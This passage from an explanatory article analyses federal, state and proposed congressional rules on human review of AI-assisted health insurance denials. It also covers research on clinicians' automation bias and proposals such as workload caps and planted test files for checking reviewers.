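Medicare Advantage plans have had similar duties since 2024. According to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, a health professional must review medical necessity denials, and plans must base decisions on the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and clinical circumstances, not on broad population data. CMS's February 2024 guidance adds that software may not apply coverage criteria the plan hasn't published or change the criteria over time.

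The federal rule is weaker on bias than California's. The Biden administration proposed rules in 2024 on discrimination by AI in Medicare Advantage, but the Trump administration did not finalize them, according to KFF. In Medicaid managed care, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must decide any denial, but the regulations don't mention AI.

No federal rule specifically addresses AI in employer plans. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of each claim, but the Labor Department has not explained what that means when software does part of the work. The department has challenged automatic denials, though. It recently alleged that a large claims administrator had denied claims in bulk without evaluating medical necessity individually. The administrator agreed to a settlement that created a fund to compensate patients, KFF reports. The case may not have involved AI, but the allegation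 closely resembles the one against Cigna.

### What other states demand

Nine states had laws on AI in prior authorization or claim review by late April 2026, according to *Federal vs. state AI rules* (Becker's Payer Issues), and more followed. The table groups some of these laws by what they require. Its sources are *State Legislative Activity* (American Medical Association, 2025), *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026) and, for Washington's audits, *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (PYMNTS).

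| Demand | States |
|---|---|
| Software may not make a denial, even partly | Texas |
| Software may not be the only basis for a denial | Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Nebraska, Washington |
| The reviewer must use independent medical judgment | Arizona, Utah |
| Insurers must disclose that they use AI | Alabama, Nebraska, Utah |
| Regulators may inspect or audit the software | California, Texas, Washington |
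| Insurers must check the software's accuracy periodically | California, Colorado, Maryland, Washington |
| Insurers must regularly report AI's part in denials | Maryland |

Texas bars an automated system from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly", so an insurer there might violate the law just by showing a doctor a recommendation to deny. Iowa lets AI do the initial review of a request as long as it isn't the sole basis for denying it, but an insurer could argue that any reviewer's signature counts as a second basis.

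Arizona's legislators started with a bill about AI, but the final version applies whether or not an insurer uses AI. It requires a medical director to individually review each medical necessity denial, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. The rule therefore applies whether the recommendation comes from a nurse, a spreadsheet or a neural network, and an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its software isn't AI.

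Maryland's insurers report every quarter whether they used AI or other software to make an adverse decision. If software screens every request, an insurer could truthfully answer yes for every denial, and the regulator would learn little about which denials the software influenced. From January 2027, Utah will require insurers to publish approval and denial statistics, which will at least let outsiders look for sudden changes.

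Illinois has extended human review to downcoding, which means paying a claim at a lower rate than the doctor billed. From 2028, a person must make or review each downcoding decision. States can also set terms for the insurance they buy. In September 2026, Connecticut announced rules on AI for its state employee health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

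Insurance industry representatives opposed a national model for such laws as premature when a group of state legislators discussed a draft in 2025, the American Medical Association reported.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on when federal law displaces state AI rules. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't preempt state laws, though the threat of a federal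 lawsuit puts pressure on states.

Congress could preempt these state laws. In 2025, Republicans tried and failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 proposed three years of preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would block new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but keep state rules for companies that deploy or use AI.

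An insurer that buys review software is a deployer, so SB 1120 would probably still apply to it under that bill. An insurer that builds its own software might argue that it is a developer and that the state can't require audits of it. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since called for "floor preemption", which would keep stricter state laws in force.

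### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have also proposed national rules for human review in Medicare Advantage. Under the Protecting Patients from Automated Denials Act, a physician would have to attest to using independent judgment for every denial that involved AI, and the health department could inspect denial data, algorithms and employee practices, according to *Conaway and Murphy Introduce Bill to Protect Patients from AI-Assisted Insurance Denials* (Office of Rep. Herb Conaway, 2026). Plans would have to keep records of these denials for ten years and report to the department every 90 days, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Murphy.

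The records would probably be more useful than the attestation. A doctor who can sign 50 denials in ten seconds can attest to them just as quickly, but an auditor could use ten years of files to compare decisions before and after an insurer changed its software.

The Doctors Not AI Act would require a licensed professional to review each patient's circumstances independently before denying care as unnecessary, according to *Landsman Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Keep AI from Making Health Care Decisions* (Office of Rep. Greg Landsman, 2026). FastDemocracy's *HR 10210* (2026) shows that the bill would amend ERISA, so it could protect workers in self-funded plans, whom state laws do not protect. It would also give patients the AI-generated information behind a decision. On December 2, 2026, Landsman and two other Democrats introduced another human-review bill, the Patients Before Algorithms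 Act, Targeted News Service reported. These bills will lapse on January 3 unless Congress passes them first.

### Three ways to put a clinician in charge

All of these laws depend on what the clinician does. An insurer whose software proposes denials could arrange the review in three ways. A doctor could sign 50 proposals in ten seconds, as a former Cigna doctor described. A clinician could read the file after seeing the software's recommendation. Or the clinician could decide before seeing the recommendation.

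| | Signing in batches | Reading after the recommendation | Deciding first |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's wording | Forbids it | Allows it | Allows it |
| "Sole basis" laws | Disputed | Allow it | Allow it |
| Proof of a violation | Signing times | Very hard to find | Signing times show the order, not the care taken |

Batch signing breaks the California rule because nobody can consider a patient's circumstances in a fifth of a second, and the insurer's own log would prove the violation. The law separately requires the reviewer to consider individual circumstances, with no exception for those that aren't "applicable." That duty would still apply if an insurer argued that a patient's history isn't applicable when a diagnosis code simply fails to match.

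An insurer could better avoid the review requirement by classifying the denial as administrative. KFF notes that state laws on AI review do not necessarily cover administrative decisions, such as whether a plan excludes a service. An insurer could write its plan to exclude a test for any diagnosis not on its accepted list, then argue that denying the test was not a medical decision. The same software could then deny the test without a clinician's review.

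A clinician who reads the file after seeing the software's recommendation satisfies the wording of California's law, even if the recommendation determines the clinician's decision. The law forbids software to "supplant" that decision, but to prove a violation, a regulator would have to show that the clinician would have decided differently without the recommendation.

A regulator can't interpret how often reviewers agree with the software without knowing how often the software is wrong. If 5% of its proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer has less than a 1% chance of agreeing with 100 in a row, so an unbroken run would be suspicious. If only 1% are wrong, that chance is 37%.

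Clinicians can legally decide a request before seeing the software's recommendation everywhere, and this is easy to document because the system can hide the recommendation until they enter a decision. But if the software approves strong requests itself and sends only the weak ones to clinicians, they already know that it didn't approve any request they receive. To make the review blind, the insurer would have to mix in requests that the software would have approved.

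### Experiments on automation bias

The best experiments on clinicians and AI test diagnosis, not claim review. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups and had them diagnose the same six written cases. Both groups could consult advice from ChatGPT, but the researchers had deliberately put errors into one group's advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training and were free to ignore the advice.

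Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

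Explanations may not fix this either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases of breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11. Showing them which parts of an X-ray had driven the model's answer did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model. Laws that rely on disclosing more about the software to reviewers may therefore not make them better at spotting its mistakes.

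Whether the clinician decides first may also matter less than expected. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 clinicians to diagnose cases with ordinary resources, with an AI that gave its opinion first, or with one that gave it second. Accuracy was 75% with ordinary resources, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. However, the AI alone scored 90%, so the experiment mainly tested good advice, and the argument for having the clinician decide first is strongest when the advice is often wrong.

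None of these clinicians had a daily quota or worked for a company that saved money when they agreed with the software. Both pressures would probably make automation bias worse. Claim reviewers, however, have written coverage rules to check against, which might make mistakes easier to catch. An experiment could settle how much the software's recommendation influences claim reviewers by giving them real denied files and changing only that recommendation.

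### Can a human-review rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. Green also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed software look safe enough to adopt and by letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto the person who signs off on the decision.

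The argument is about government, but it also applies to insurers. Suppose software proposes 1,000 denials, of which 50 are wrongful, and nobody reviews them. Now suppose a regulator, reassured by a human-review rule, permits worse software that proposes 100 wrongful denials. If reviewers catch 46% of the mistakes, the rate at which the most experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions, 54 wrongful denials get through instead of 50, and the rule has made patients slightly worse off. If the software stayed the same, the rule would help patients by reducing wrongful denials from 50 to 27.

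Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. An insurer could produce such evidence by testing its reviewers on files with known answers and publishing how many mistakes they caught. SB 1120 requires plans to review the software's accuracy but not to test whether their clinicians catch its errors.

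KFF Health News reported that most of the state bills Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had seen would require a human to sign off on AI's proposals, but that he sees deeper problems than the bills' limited reach.

Supporters of human review reply that someone has to answer for a denial. Tom Barrett, a Republican sponsor of the Doctors Not AI Act, wants patients to know that a qualified professional is "ultimately accountable" (Office of Rep. Tom Barrett, *Protecting Patients From AI Insurance Denials*, 2026). A reviewing doctor can lose their license, and a treating physician who has the reviewer's direct phone number can ask them to explain the decision.

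Requiring every denial letter to name the professional responsible also gives regulators evidence, because they can collect the letters and count each person's denials. ProPublica needed leaked records to do this for Cheryl Dopke at Cigna. At about 3,000 denials a day, she would have had less than ten seconds for each, even if she spent an eight-hour day on nothing else. A regulator could make this calculation without access to the software or an expert opinion on any patient.

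But the named doctor may have had little control over the result, because managers set the caseload, buy the software and choose its threshold. If a regulator punishes only the person who signed, the company can hire another doctor and keep the same target. The record is most useful when regulators use it to hold the company responsible for the workload.

### Stronger versions of the rule

SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review. If legislators added a four-minute minimum, insurers could meet it by leaving each file open that long, or by keeping several open at once. A company that used to allow 12 minutes might also decide that four was now the legal standard and shorten its reviews.

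A limit on workload would be harder to evade. Dividing a reviewer's paid hours by the number of decisions gives the most time each decision could have received on average. A cap of 60 decisions in an eight-hour day would allow eight minutes for each, and reviewers who rushed could not exceed it. Gail Miller's quota at EviCore was at least 15 decisions an hour, which left at most four minutes for each on average. The cap would have to count approvals as well as denials, or a company could have reviewers rush the denials and use the saved time for approvals.

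Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the software without being punished. Sen. Ed Markey's *Right to Override Act* would require health organizations that use AI for clinical decisions to adopt policies that keep the AI's output from replacing a professional's independent judgment. A similar protection for claim reviewers would have to cover performance scores, because a manager who counts finished cases can penalize reviewers for disagreeing with the software without mentioning the disagreement.

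A regulator could test a reviewer directly by planting files in which the software's recommendation is known to be wrong. Suppose a careful reviewer rejects 80% of those recommendations and an inattentive one rejects 20%. If the test has ten planted files and a reviewer must reject at least five of the recommendations to pass, the careful reviewer would fail less than 1% of the time and the inattentive one would pass about 3% of the time. The insurer must not know which files are planted, and the regulator must make sure that no real patient gets a letter about one.

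Careful review may cost insurers less than they fear. If 12 minutes of a doctor's time costs $30, an insurer that wrongly denies the $200 test from the earlier example still gains $145 on average when 5% of patients appeal and all of them win, compared with $174 under batch signing. Wrongful denials would remain profitable, so the rule would have to work by catching mistakes. But if each denial again cost a few hundred dollars, the insurer would go back to paying for every test.
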